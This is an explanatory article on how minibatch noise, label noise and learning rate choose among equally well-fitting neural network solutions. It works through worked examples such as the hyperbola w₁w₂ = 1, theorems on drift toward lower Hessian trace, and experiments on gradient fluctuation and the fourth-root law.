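# How gradient noise, label noise and large learning rates select among equally good neural network solutions

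## What is a tie between solutions, and what would it mean to settle it?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights until the network's outputs match a set of examples, each of which pairs an input with a label, the output the network should give. Modern networks tend to have far more weights than they need to fit the examples, so an enormous number of weight settings fit equally well. A training run ends at one of these settings, and which one depends partly on things that have little to do with the data, such as the starting weights, the order of the examples and the size of the training steps.

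Some of these influences are random. The randomness might still push every run toward the same kind of solution, in which case separate runs should end up alike. Or it might just scatter the runs among different kinds of solutions.

### Loss, gradient and noise

The loss L(θ) is a number that measures how badly a network with weights θ fits the examples. A common choice is the squared difference between output and label, summed over the examples. The gradient ∇L(θ) lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and gradient descent lowers the loss by stepping repeatedly against it:

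θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

The number η is the learning rate, or step size. Computing the exact gradient requires a pass through all the data, which is slow, so practitioners mostly use stochastic gradient descent (SGD). SGD computes the gradient on a small random batch of examples, and the batch size is the number of examples in it. The batch gradient equals the full gradient plus an error, called minibatch noise, which averages to zero and shrinks as the batch grows. Some training methods deliberately add more randomness. Label noise adds new random errors to the labels at every step, and dropout switches off a random subset of neurons. Noise that averages to zero can still move the weights steadily in one direction, because its effect depends on how the loss curves.

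The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes that curvature. Each of its eigenvalues gives the curvature along one direction in weight space. For the loss ½(100u² + v²), the eigenvalues are 100 and 1, so the loss rises steeply when u changes and gently when v does. The largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness, here 100, and the sum of all the eigenvalues is the trace, here 101. A flatter solution has less curvature, but whether one solution is flatter than another can depend on the measure. A solution with eigenvalues 51 and 50 has the same trace as this one but about half the sharpness.

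### Why the solutions form a surface

Suppose a network has D weights and one numerical output, and the training set has n examples. Fitting the examples exactly means solving n equations in D unknowns. Each equation generally removes one dimension from the set of solutions, which leaves D − n. With a million weights and ten thousand examples, the set of exact solutions would have 990,000 dimensions.

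Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, proved this count for networks with smooth activation functions (the nonlinear function that each neuron applies to its input). The zero-loss set is a smooth surface of dimension D − n, possibly after an arbitrarily small change to the labels to rule out coincidences in which some equations are not independent. Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, directly require the n gradients of the network's outputs with respect to its weights to be linearly independent at every solution. If each example has k outputs, it contributes k equations, and D − kn dimensions remain.

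None of this guarantees that a perfect solution exists. Cooper proved that one does when the last hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are examples, which is wider than in most real networks. *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020) suggests, without proof, that much narrower networks should also have one. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, a loss that approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit, so for them the surface is an idealisation of a long, nearly flat valley.

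Cooper showed that at a solution the Hessian has n positive eigenvalues and D − n zero eigenvalues. The zero eigenvalues correspond to directions along the surface of solutions, where the loss is constant. The smallest example has two weights and one data point. The network computes f(x) = w₂w₁x and is trained on the input 1 with label 1, so its solutions form the hyperbola w₂w₁ = 1. At each solution, the Hessian of the squared loss has one zero eigenvalue and one equal to 2(w₁² + w₂²). The second eigenvalue is 4 at w₁ = w₂ = 1 and about 200 at w₁ = 10, w₂ = 0.1, so the curvature differs fiftyfold between these points even though the loss is zero at both.

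A hyperbola also has two branches, and no path through solutions connects them. Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*, counted such disconnected pieces for networks that multiply the input by l square matrices in turn, with data that force every matrix to be invertible. There are 2^(l−1) pieces at any width, because the determinant of an invertible matrix is either positive or negative and can't change sign without passing through zero. In a network with three layers of one weight each, adding a skip connection (a link that carries the input past some layers) reduces the number of pieces from four to three. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) proves that when a network has no neurons to spare, adding one neuron to each layer joins its separate equivalent minima into a single connected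 set.

The term "solution manifold" means one connected piece of the set of solutions. Moving along one piece can't take the weights to another, because the pieces are separated by regions of higher loss.

### Three ties

Two solutions are tied when they have the same training loss. Two tied solutions may give networks that behave identically or differently, and the differences vary from tie to tie.

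Many tied weight settings compute exactly the same function. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, catalogue the transformations between such settings. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the function unchanged, so a layer of 100 neurons has 100! equivalent orderings, or roughly 10 to the power 158. Networks with the common ReLU activation, which passes positive inputs through and sets negative ones to zero, can also be rescaled continuously. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and its bias (the constant it adds) by any α > 0 and dividing its outgoing weights by α leaves the output unchanged for every input. But rescaling can change the curvature a great deal, as on the hyperbola, so noise may strongly affect which of these settings training reaches without affecting the function the network computes.

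Tied weights can compute different functions that agree on the training examples, and the choice between them then affects the network's behaviour. In linear regression with more variables than observations, the textbook case, some variable always has a positive coefficient in one best-fitting solution and a negative coefficient in another (*The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness*, 2012). Such differences can also go undetected in ordinary testing. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on new data from the same distribution as the training data. They changed only the random seed in pipelines for vision, medical imaging, language and health records. The resulting predictors performed similarly on standard held-out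 data but differently on stress tests, which probe behaviour the standard test leaves out. A bad training set could explain a defect that all the predictors share, but not one that appears only with some seeds.

A tie between cues is a more structured kind of tie. A cue is a feature of the input that predicts the label in the training data. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, built training sets in which several cues predict the label perfectly. For example, each label might have its own size, shape and colour. The test objects then combine cues from different labels. If small objects had label 1 in training, triangles label 2 and blue objects label 3, the network's answer for a small blue triangle shows which cue it uses. With three labels, a network that relies on colour alone scores 100% when colour defines the right answer but only 33% when shape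 does. No weight setting solves both the colour task and the shape task, but every setting that solves either one fits the training set.

### The two-cue problem

The simplest cue tie fits on one line. Let each input consist of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and let x₂ = c·x₁ in every training example. A linear predictor with coefficients w₁ and w₂ outputs

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = (w₁ + c·w₂)x₁

so the data fix only the combined contribution w₁ + c·w₂. If that has to equal 1 and c = 2, the pairs (1, 0), (0, ½) and (−1, 1) all fit perfectly. Now test on an input where the cues come apart, say x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. The three predictors output 1, 0 and −1.

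Statisticians call this a failure of identification. *On identification in ill-posed linear regression* (2025) uses a perfectly correlated pair of variables as its toy example of coefficients losing their usual meaning. One remedy is to penalize the coefficients. *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* (Zou and Hastie, 2005) introduced the elastic net, which tends to keep or drop strongly correlated variables together. Other rules would put all the weight on a single cue. Both approaches settle the tie, but they have opposite consequences on the test input.

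The constant c sets the relative size of the cues without making either more informative. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) draws a related distinction between a feature's predictivity and its availability, which is roughly how easily a network can pick the feature up from the input. In its theoretical account, greater availability can outweigh lower predictivity in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, while a linear model has no such bias. So c may matter, and how much depends on the network. If w₁ and w₂ are the trained weights, every batch gradient points along (1, c), so neither minibatch noise nor label noise can move a run along the line of solutions, and the starting weights alone determine the split. Noise can have more influence on the split in networks that build each coefficient out of several weights.

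### What a seed controls

Computers generate the randomness in training from a starting number called the seed. The seed determines the initial weights, the order of the data, the dropout masks (which neurons dropout switches off at each step) and any random augmentation of the inputs, such as flipping or cropping images. "Different seeds" therefore usually means that all of these changed together.

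Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, gave each source of randomness its own seed and varied one at a time, training a small image classifier with about 90% accuracy 100 times per source. Two networks that differed only in their initial weights disagreed on 10.7% of test images, compared with 10.6% for data order alone, 10.7% for augmentation alone and 10.7% when everything varied at once. Changing the last binary digit of a single initial weight produced nearly as much variability. Training amplifies any difference to roughly the same level, so these figures don't measure separate contributions from each source.

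### Selector or source of arbitrariness

To say whether noise settles a tie, one has to choose something to measure on the finished network, such as its output on an input where the cues come apart. Call it m. Across many runs the variance of m splits exactly into two parts:

total variance = variance between starting points + average variance within a starting point

The variance between starting points measures how much the average result differs across sets of initial weights. The variance within a starting point measures how much results differ among runs that share their initial weights and differ only in noise. Full-batch gradient descent without any noise has no variance within a starting point, and its total variance serves as the baseline.

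Noise acts as a selector if it makes runs with different seeds end more alike than they would have without it. It acts as a source of arbitrariness to the extent that runs from the same initial weights end differently. Suppose that without noise, the share of the prediction resting on cue 1 ranges evenly from 0 to 1, depending on the initial weights. Noise that brings every run to one half is a pure selector. If noise instead sends each run to 0 or 1 at random with equal probability, it erases the influence of the initial weights but makes the runs agree less than before. Those runs still agree perfectly on the number of cues in use, because noise has selected solutions that use one cue while leaving the choice of cue to chance.

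The baseline matters because runs can agree for reasons unrelated to noise. Scimeca and colleagues trained three types of network on coloured shapes whose cues were equally predictive, so solutions based on different cues tied on training loss. The networks relied on colour far more than on any other cue, with little variation over ten random initialisations. This shows a strong preference somewhere in the combination of architecture, data and training, but we can't attribute it to noise without a noise-free comparison.

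The standard experiment for testing arbitrariness is instability analysis, introduced in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019). It trains two copies of a network with different data orders and augmentations, then measures the error at points along the straight line between the trained networks. A rise in error along the line, called a barrier, means that the copies ended in separate low-error regions. According to the summary in *Model Merging* (2026), standard vision models show no barrier if they are copied a little way into training. In *The Butterfly Effect* (2025), Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues gave both copies identical noise but slightly changed the weights of one. At the very start of training, changing a single weight was enough to produce a barrier. Reordering the neurons to match the copies didn't lower it, which suggests that the networks differed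 in function and not just in the order of their neurons, though a better matching method might still find an alignment.

The lack of a barrier between two networks is only limited evidence that they behave alike. Kwok and colleagues note that networks without a barrier between them still differ in their internal representations, probably because they process individual examples differently. When Summers and Dinneen kept runs identical for the first 50 of 500 passes through the data and then let the noise differ, the final accuracies varied nearly as much as when the noise differed from the start. Two runs can share a region of weight space and still give different results on a test of cue use, so that test has to be run directly.

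Selection among weights may leave a network's behaviour unchanged. Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the identity*, trained a network of two matrices to reproduce its input from noisy labels. Any invertible first matrix works if the second one undoes it. In every run, SGD brought the first matrix's singular values, the factors by which it stretches space in different directions, close to values determined by the label noise. The noise did not determine the matrix's rotation. In the version with one weight per layer, noise moved each run to (1, 1) or (−1, −1), depending on the starting point. All of these solutions compute the same function, so the noise selected strongly among weights without affecting behaviour.

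## How can noise that averages to zero push the weights in one direction?

The network with one weight per layer, whose solutions form the hyperbola w₁w₂ = 1, is small enough to follow step by step. Let r = w₁w₂ − 1 be the residual, the gap between the output and the label, and let the loss be ½r². (The factor ½ is a common convention, and it halves the curvature figures given earlier for this example.) One step of gradient descent is

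w₁ ← w₁ − ηr·w₂

w₂ ← w₂ − ηr·w₁

Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. It changes w₁² and w₂² at the same rate, −2r·w₁w₂, so their difference w₁² − w₂², called the imbalance, stays fixed. A run that starts with a large imbalance therefore ends at a solution on the hyperbola that has the same imbalance.

Steps of finite size break the rule. Adding and subtracting the two updates shows that a step multiplies w₁ + w₂ by 1 − ηr and multiplies w₁ − w₂ by 1 + ηr. The imbalance is the product of the sum and the difference, so the step multiplies it by

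(1 − ηr)(1 + ηr) = 1 − η²r²

*The Map Behind the Flow* (Hofmann, 2026) derives this identity and shows that it still holds at every step when the labels are noisy, with r measured against the noisy label. Only the square of r appears, so errors in either direction shrink the imbalance. The same arithmetic leaves an investor 1% down after a 10% gain and a 10% loss.

Suppose η = 0.1 and the weights start at the solution (2, ½), where the imbalance is 3.75. If noise raises the label from 1 to 2, the step leads to (2.05, 0.7). If noise lowers the label to 0, the step leads to (1.95, 0.3). The average of these two points is (2, ½), so this step does not move the weights on average. But the imbalance falls to 3.7125 at both points. If gradient flow then carries the weights back to the hyperbola, it preserves that imbalance, so both points lead to the same solution, about (1.991, 0.502), which is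 slightly closer to (1, 1) than the starting point.

With noise at every step, this continues until the imbalance is gone. The only balanced solutions are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). They are also the flattest, because the curvature across the hyperbola equals the square root of (imbalance² + 4). The starting point determines which one a run reaches. Each step multiplies w₁ + w₂ by 1 − ηr, which is positive as long as ηr stays below 1, so the sum keeps its sign. A run that starts with a positive sum therefore ends near (1, 1), and one that starts with a negative sum ends near (−1, −1).

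However, a step enlarges the imbalance if η|r| exceeds √2, and Gaussian noise will occasionally produce a residual that large. Hofmann shows that for η below 1 and weak noise, the steps that shrink the imbalance outweigh those that enlarge it, so the imbalance still decays exponentially near the balanced solution.

The noise also has to persist. In noiseless gradient descent, r goes to zero, the factor 1 − η²r² goes to 1, and the imbalance stops changing after a small shift. Minibatch noise also vanishes when the network fits every example exactly, because every residual is then zero and so is the gradient of any batch. Label noise persists because it keeps the residuals nonzero even at a perfect solution.

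The direction of the kicks matters as well as their persistence. Label noise moves the weights along (w₂, w₁), which is perpendicular to the hyperbola. Noise added independently to each weight would also push them randomly along the hyperbola. *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) found that, in a network of this kind, the imbalance stays constant without noise, diverges under independent Gaussian noise on the weights, and decays to zero under SGD. *On regularization of gradient descent, layer imbalance and flat minima* (2020) found that the imbalance stays constant when SGD moves continuously, but falls at a rate proportional to the variance of the noise when SGD moves in discrete steps.

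### Fast motion across the valley, slow motion along it

Larger networks have no identity this simple, but the mechanism carries over. Picture the solutions as the floor of a valley. Let z be the position along the floor and x the distance to one side of it, and suppose the loss is

L = ½h(z)x²

The loss is zero everywhere on the floor, and h(z) is the curvature of the walls, which may vary from place to place.

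Across the valley, two effects compete. The gradient pulls x back toward zero, and the noise keeps knocking it away:

x ← (1 − ηh)x + noise

A random motion with a pull back to the centre is called an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process. It soon settles into a steady jitter whose size depends on how strong the kicks are. For label noise with variance σ² and batch size B, the noise in the gradient has variance σ²h/B, proportional to the curvature. This is because the noise in an example's gradient is its label error times the gradient of the network's output, and at a perfect solution the Hessian consists of the same output gradients, multiplied together in pairs and averaged over the examples. Steeper directions therefore receive stronger kicks, and they also have a stronger pull. Balancing the two gives

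variance of x = λ/(2 − ηh), where λ = ησ²/B

When η is small, this is about λ/2 whatever the curvature, so the jitter is equally wide in every direction with curvature.

Now look along the floor. The slope of the loss in the z direction is ½h′(z)x², where h′ is the rate at which the curvature changes along the valley. The slope contains x², so it has the same sign whether the weights are on the left or the right of the floor. The jitter averages to zero but its square doesn't. Replacing x² by its average, λ/2, gives an average slope of λh′(z)/4, and each step moves z by

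−ηλh′(z)/4

The weights drift toward places where the valley is wider. The curvature is a second derivative of the loss, so h′ is a third derivative, and this is the term that converts random motion into a steady force. In a general network, with ξ for the displacement from a solution, the gradient is approximately

Hξ + ½∇³L(ξ, ξ)

where ∇³L collects all the third derivatives. The first term averages to zero over the jitter. The second is quadratic in ξ, and its average survives.

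The average force also acts across the valley, but the walls hold the weights in place there, so it shifts them only slightly. Along the floor no force opposes it, so the tiny displacements add up. According to Li and colleagues, the jitter has a size of order √η, where η is the learning rate, and loses its correlation with earlier jitter after roughly 1/η steps, while the drift covers a distance of order η² per step. With a small learning rate, the drift is therefore very slow and may not matter in a training run of realistic length.

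The drifts from all the directions across the valley add up to gradient descent on λ·tr(H)/4, restricted to the solution manifold. At a perfect solution, the Hessian trace tr(H) equals the squared length of the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights, averaged over the training examples. A low trace means that small changes to the weights barely change the outputs.

For the hyperbola, this rule shrinks the imbalance by a fraction η²σ² per step, which agrees with the average of the exact identity when η is small. But noise doesn't always balance the layers. Hofmann also treats a network with k outputs, whose first layer is a vector x of k weights and whose second layer is a single weight y that multiplies them all. The difference |x|² − y² then obeys a similar identity, with an extra term that pushes it upward whenever the residual is not aligned with x. If the label noise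 is equally strong on every output, averaging that identity gives a resting point at |x|² = k·y². This unbalanced solution is exactly the one with the smallest trace.

Arditi and colleagues derive the same quantity with a shorter argument. A gradient step of finite size roughly follows gradient flow on a slightly different loss, with an added term equal to η/4 times the squared length of the gradient. Averaged over noisy batches at a perfect solution, the added term is λ·tr(H)/4. They use the minimisers of this term as predictions to test against training runs, and note that the argument doesn't prove SGD converges to them.

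### From a local push to a regulariser

*Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (Blanc, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) gave the first proof for general networks. It covers networks of any width and depth with smooth activations, trained on squared error with independent, bounded label noise. The theorem applies to a limited stretch of training near one perfect solution θ*. If the trace has a non-zero slope along the manifold at θ*, a run that starts within √η of θ* moves away by at least a constant times η^0.4 after η^(−1.6) steps, and the trace falls by an amount of the same order. If the slope is zero, the run stays within η^0.44 of θ* throughout. Both results hold with a probability that approaches 1 very quickly as η shrinks.

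The exponent 0.4 is what one would expect from a drift of η² per step over η^(−1.6) steps. The result is only local because η^0.4 goes to zero with η. The theorem establishes that the push exists and which way it points, but not where it eventually takes the weights. Over this many steps, it also can't distinguish a minimum of the trace from a saddle or a maximum, because the slope is zero at all of them.

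Experiments by Blanc and colleagues go further than their theorem and bear on whether separate runs agree. They trained two-layer ReLU networks to fit a curve through 12 points. Five networks trained without label noise passed through all the points but followed visibly different curves in between, depending on the initial weights. Ten networks trained with label noise, also from random starts, produced simple curves made of nearly straight pieces. Here, unlike on the hyperbola, the noise changed the function. In one pair of runs, the length of the fitted curve settled at about 5.2 without label noise and fell to about 4.3 with it. Most of that fall came long after the training loss had stopped falling.

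The simple curves have a theoretical explanation. When such a network fits one-dimensional data with a curve that switches between bending upward and bending downward more often than the points require, a slight adjustment can lower the trace while preserving the fit. The argument treats the slope of the ReLU function at its kink as zero, although it is undefined there, so the main theorem does not quite cover this case.

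In a second experiment, the task was to recover an unknown 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,500 linear measurements, starting from the identity matrix. Training error quickly went to zero with and without label noise. Test error levelled off at a high value without label noise, but adding the noise brought it to zero, again on a much longer timescale.

Blanc and colleagues also point out that label noise of ±δ is equivalent to ordinary SGD on a dataset containing each example twice, once with label y + δ and once with label y − δ. The randomness then comes entirely from the choice of examples, and no network can fit both copies. This suggests that ordinary minibatch noise might have a similar effect on data that the network can't fit perfectly, though they leave that question open.

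Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, turned the local push into a result about long runs. They objected that the movement in the earlier theorem had to be so small, given the number of weights and the spread of the curvatures, that it couldn't affect the network's predictions. Their proof links many short stretches together, each with a new reference point, and shows that SGD with label noise behaves like gradient descent on the loss L + λR, where

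R(θ) = −(1/2η) tr log(1 − ηH/2)

λ = ησ²/B

R is the regulariser, the quantity that the noise penalises in addition to the loss, and λ is its strength. The logarithm is a matrix logarithm, so each eigenvalue h of the Hessian contributes its own term:

−(1/2η) log(1 − ηh/2) = h/4 + ηh²/16 + η²h³/48 + …

As η goes to zero, only h/4 remains, so R becomes tr(H)/4, which matches the valley argument. Using the exact variance λ/(2 − ηh) in that argument, instead of approximating it as λ/2, gives the full formula.

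The learning rate affects the penalty through both λ and R. A larger η increases λ and so strengthens the whole penalty, just as a smaller batch does, and doubling both η and B leaves λ unchanged. Within R, η changes the relative weight of the eigenvalues. With η = 0.1, an eigenvalue of 1 contributes 0.256, close to the 0.25 given by the small-η formula h/4, but an eigenvalue of 18 contributes 11.5 instead of 4.5. The force on an eigenvalue is larger than in the small-η formula by a factor of 1/(1 − ηh/2), which is 1.05 in the first case and 10 in the second. As the largest eigenvalue approaches 2/η, R becomes approximately proportional to the sharpness. Training therefore penalizes total curvature when the learning rate is small, and mostly the curvature in the sharpest direction when it is large.

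The two-weight example supports the correction. At (1, 1) the curvature is 2, so the formula predicts a force 1/(1 − η) times stronger than the small-η value. Hofmann's separate calculation of how fast the imbalance decays near that point contains the same factor.

### What "converges to a stationary point" leaves open

The theorem of Damian and colleagues is weaker than their paper's title suggests, because it doesn't guarantee that the weights approach a flat minimiser. It shows that, with high probability, at some step before a stated limit, the weights come within a distance γ of a point where the gradient of L/λ + R has length at most ε. Such a point is nearly stationary, meaning that its gradient is close to zero, but this can be true near saddles and maxima as well as minima.

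Dividing by λ keeps the claim from being trivial. The regulariser is so weak that any minimum of L is already nearly stationary for L + λR, so without the division a run could meet the standard even if the noise had no influence on it. Dividing by λ means that the gradient of R must be small too. The allowance γ is needed because the jitter never stops, so the weights can only hover around a point. The claim also requires the run to start close to a solution with nearly zero loss, and η to stay below 2 divided by the sharpness by some margin. Greater accuracy requires a smaller λ.

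The statement doesn't cover the last step of training, so a run might reach such a point and later leave it. The point also need not be the flattest solution available, or even a local minimum of R. If the manifold contains several stationary points, runs from different starting weights may approach different ones. These limitations don't matter for the hyperbola, because the trace has a single stationary point on each branch, but nobody knows how many stationary points there are for a real network.

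In the same paper, Damian and colleagues showed the effect at a more realistic scale by training ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They started from two sets of weights that classified every training image correctly but did badly on new images. The first came from full-batch gradient descent and scored 76% on test images. The second came from making the network memorise random labels before training it on the real ones, and scored 48%. Ordinary SGD would barely move the weights from either starting point. When they flipped 20% of the labels at random at each step, the networks moved to flatter solutions. From the first starting point, the networks matched the accuracy of ordinary SGD started from random weights, and from the second they came within one percentage point of it. Test accuracy rose as the trace fell,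 and the effect was stronger at larger learning rates.

These results are medians over three seeds. They are good evidence that label noise can remove the effect of a bad starting point, but weaker evidence that it determines which cue a network uses when several work equally well. The experiment measured only accuracy and curvature, and neither shows which features a network uses.

### The limiting equation

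To find out whether runs with different noise end in the same place, one needs an equation for the whole path along the manifold. Li and colleagues derived it by speeding up time. They let one unit of time t stand for 1/η² steps, which is how long a drift of η² per step takes to cover a fixed distance, and then let η go to zero. The jitter across the valley shrinks away and leaves a path Y(t) that stays on the manifold. It obeys

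dY = Σ∥^½ dW − ½H⁺∇³L[Σ∥]dt − P∇³L[H⁺Σ⊥∥]dt − ½P∇³L[M]dt

Σ is the covariance of the gradient noise, which gives the strength of the noise in each direction and the correlations between directions. Σ∥ is the part along the manifold, Σ⊥ is the part across it, and Σ⊥∥ gives the correlation between the two. P keeps only the component of a vector along the manifold, and H⁺ is the inverse of the Hessian H in the directions that have curvature. M solves HM + MH = Σ⊥ and is, up to a factor of η, the covariance of the jitter across the valley.

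The first term, the diffusion, moves the weights at random along the manifold, because W is Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk. The second term is a correction that keeps the random walk on the manifold where the manifold bends. The third and fourth terms make up the drift. The third arises only when noise across the valley is correlated with noise along it. The fourth is the force from the valley argument, the third derivative applied to the covariance of the jitter.

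For label noise with one example per batch, Σ = σ²H at every perfect solution. The Hessian has zero curvature along the manifold, so label noise has zero strength there as well. Σ∥ and Σ⊥∥ are both zero, and the first three terms vanish. In the final term, M equals σ²/2 in every direction across the valley. What remains is

dY = −(σ²/4) P∇tr(H) dt

The equation no longer contains the random term dW, so the motion isn't random even though noise drives it. This is because, as on the hyperbola, changing a label can only push the weights in directions that change the network's output on some training example, and directions along the manifold leave all the training outputs unchanged.

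In the limit of small learning rates, label noise selects a solution deterministically. The path starts at the point that gradient flow would reach from the initial weights, and the slope of the trace determines the rest. Two runs with the same initial weights but different label noise therefore follow the same path. At a real learning rate, the runs still scatter on the order of √λ in each direction across the valley, and small deviations build up along it.

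Label noise eliminates the variance between starting points if they all lead to the same manifold and the trace has a single minimum there, because every run then ends at the same solution. If the trace has several minima, or the runs begin on separate manifolds, the solution a run reaches still depends on its starting weights. Noise won't help runs cross between basins when the learning rate η is small, since Li and colleagues expect the number of steps needed to grow exponentially in 1/η. Where the trace is the same everywhere, as it is for the linear two-cue predictor, the equation predicts no drift.

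Shalova, Schlichting and Peletier (2024), in *Singular-limit analysis of gradient descent with noise injection*, derived the same kind of equation for a much broader class of noisy training methods. With label noise, they again found a deterministic flow toward lower trace. With minibatch noise on data that the network fits perfectly, they found no motion on this timescale, as expected, since this noise disappears at a solution.

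If the noise is instead equally strong in all directions, Σ∥ isn't zero and the diffusion term stays. Li and colleagues show that the weights then perform Brownian motion on the manifold, together with a drift toward a smaller sum of the logarithms of the non-zero eigenvalues. Runs from the same start therefore end in different places, though they are still more likely to end in some regions than in others. The shortcut based on the squared length of the gradient fails here because that length is constant when the noise is equally strong everywhere on the manifold, so the shortcut would predict that no region is more likely than another.

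The drift need not settle at any point. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (Li, Wen and Lyu, 2025) describes it as a semi-gradient. At each moment the weights descend a weighted sum of curvatures. The local noise sets the coefficients in this sum, and the descent treats them as fixed even though they change during training. For label noise this makes no difference, because M is the same multiple of the identity matrix everywhere. For other noise there may be no single quantity that keeps falling, and Damian and colleagues constructed an example in which minibatch SGD circles forever. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) adds that SGD noise, which is often compared to temperature, depends on the weights and the data, so training need not reach the kind of equilibrium that a physical system reaches at a fixed temperature.

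Which solution the noise selects also depends on the optimiser. Most large networks are trained with Adam, which gives each weight its own step size based on the recent size of its gradients. Li, Wen and Lyu proved that under label noise Adam lowers a different quantity, the sum of the square roots of the Hessian's diagonal entries, if its step sizes adapt slowly enough. On the hyperbola that sum is |w₁| + |w₂|, which is smallest at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so Adam and SGD move towards the same solutions. When the solutions form a tilted ellipse, the two optimisers end up at different points. In a simulation with two weights and label noise of ±0.5, SGD moved to the flattest point, at the tip of the ellipse, while Adam settled where one of the weights was closer to zero.

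## Does noise always lead to flatter solutions?

Label noise moves a network toward a lower Hessian trace if the network has a single output or if the noise is equally strong on every output. Real tasks may not meet either condition. When some outputs are noisier than others, training can end at a solution far sharper than the flattest one. Parameterizing the same network with a different set of weights can also change which solution the noise leads to.

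### Gradient fluctuation and curvature

Arditi and colleagues predict the destination with a quantity called the entropic loss:

F(θ) = L(θ) + (η/4)·E|g(θ)|²

Here L is the population loss, the average loss over all examples the data source could produce. The vector g is the gradient on a random batch, and E is the average over batches.

The extra term is the finite-step correction from the previous section. Over a time η, gradient flow moves the weights by about −η∇L + (η²/2)H∇L, while a step of gradient descent moves them by −η∇L. Adding (η/4)|∇L|² to the loss changes the flow's movement by −(η²/2)H∇L, which cancels the difference up to an error of order η³. Arditi and colleagues apply the correction to each batch and then average over batches.

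The average squared batch gradient has two parts:

E|g|² = |∇L|² + (1/B) × (variance of the gradient across single examples)

∇L is zero at a solution, so only the second part remains. The entropic loss is therefore lowest at the solutions where the gradient varies least across examples.

Low fluctuation and low curvature are different things. Suppose the loss is squared error and each output j has independent label noise with variance σⱼ². Let sⱼ be the average squared length of that output's gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to the weights. Up to constant factors,

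Hessian trace = s₁ + s₂ + …

gradient fluctuation = σ₁²s₁ + σ₂²s₂ + …

The trace weights every output equally, while the fluctuation weights noisier outputs more heavily. Training can lower the fluctuation by making the noisy outputs less sensitive, even if the less noisy outputs become much more sensitive. With one output, the two quantities are proportional, which is why noise leads to flat solutions in the theorems for single-output networks.

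### The fourth-root law

Arditi and colleagues tested the prediction on their task, in which a network learns to reproduce its input from noisy labels. The network computes A₂A₁x, where A₁ = I + W₁ and A₂ = I + W₂ are its effective layers and the identity matrix I represents a skip connection. The network solves the task when A₂ undoes A₁, and the simplest solution is W₁ = W₂ = 0.

Let λᵢ be the noise variance on output i, scaled so that the variances average 1. If the first layer stretches coordinate i by a factor aᵢ, the second has to stretch it by 1/aᵢ. The gradient fluctuation is then proportional to the sum over all coordinates of

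aᵢ² + λᵢ/aᵢ²

Each term is smallest when aᵢ is the fourth root of λᵢ. The Hessian trace is proportional to the same sum with each λᵢ replaced by 1, so it is smallest when every aᵢ equals 1. If the noise is uniform, the original sum and the trace are smallest at the same values of aᵢ.

For two outputs with noise variances 1/16 and 31/16, the fourth-root rule gives stretching factors of ½ and about 1.18. The resulting solution has 18% lower gradient fluctuation than the flattest solution, but a 59% higher trace.

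SGD followed this rule closely in a 16-dimensional network. In five runs with a learning rate of 0.005 and batches of 16, the singular values of the first layer were close to the predicted fourth roots and barely varied between runs. Arditi and colleagues then tried nine combinations of learning rate and batch size, with ten runs of each and noise variances spanning a factor of 100. The average error in A₁ᵀA₁, which describes how the first layer stretches space, was between 0.5% and 4.8%. The error would have been 58.5% if SGD had reached the flattest solution, A₁ = I.

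Deeper networks showed the same pattern in their first and last layers. Arditi and colleagues trained networks of three, four and five layers for 1.5 million steps, with six runs at each depth. The first layer's singular values were proportional to the fourth roots of the noise variances, and the last layer's were proportional to the inverses of those roots. Each middle layer stretched all directions by the same amount.

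The prediction has a known failure. In a two-dimensional test, Arditi and colleagues made both the inputs and the label noise uneven. When their axes lined up, SGD agreed well with the prediction. When the axes were 45° apart, the errors were larger, and reducing the learning rate from 0.02 to 0.005 did not remove them. Arditi and colleagues do not explain why. One possible reason is that the entropic loss relies on the drift being the slope of a single quantity, which it need not be under uneven noise.

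### The rotation that noise leaves undecided

The fourth-root rule fixes how much the first layer stretches each direction, but the layer can also rotate the result by any orthogonal matrix U, as long as the second layer rotates it back. The gradient fluctuation is the same for every U. With uniform noise, all the stretching factors are 1, so A₁ can be any orthogonal matrix.

In 16 runs with different seeds, each lasting two million steps, the first layers all ended close to orthogonal but differed from one another. Their eigenvalues spread along an arc of the unit circle, and the arc was longer when the initial weights were larger. Label noise can't push the weights directly along the solution manifold, so when the learning rate is small, the first layer's rotation comes mostly from the initial weights.

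Weight decay, a penalty γ(|W₁|² + |W₂|²) on the size of the weights, largely removes this freedom. In a residual network, the penalty measures how far the effective layers are from the identity, and any rotation increases that distance. With uniform noise and γ = 0.01, the runs whose first layer had a positive determinant moved close to W₁ = W₂ = 0. The runs with a negative determinant can't reach that solution, because it lies on a separate piece of the solution set. They moved toward a mirror reflection, with one eigenvalue at −1 and the rest at +1. Every choice of mirror has the same penalty, so the mirror's direction remains arbitrary.

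This remedy depends on the skip connections, because in a plain network weight decay would penalise the size of A₁ and A₂ themselves, which is the same for every rotation.

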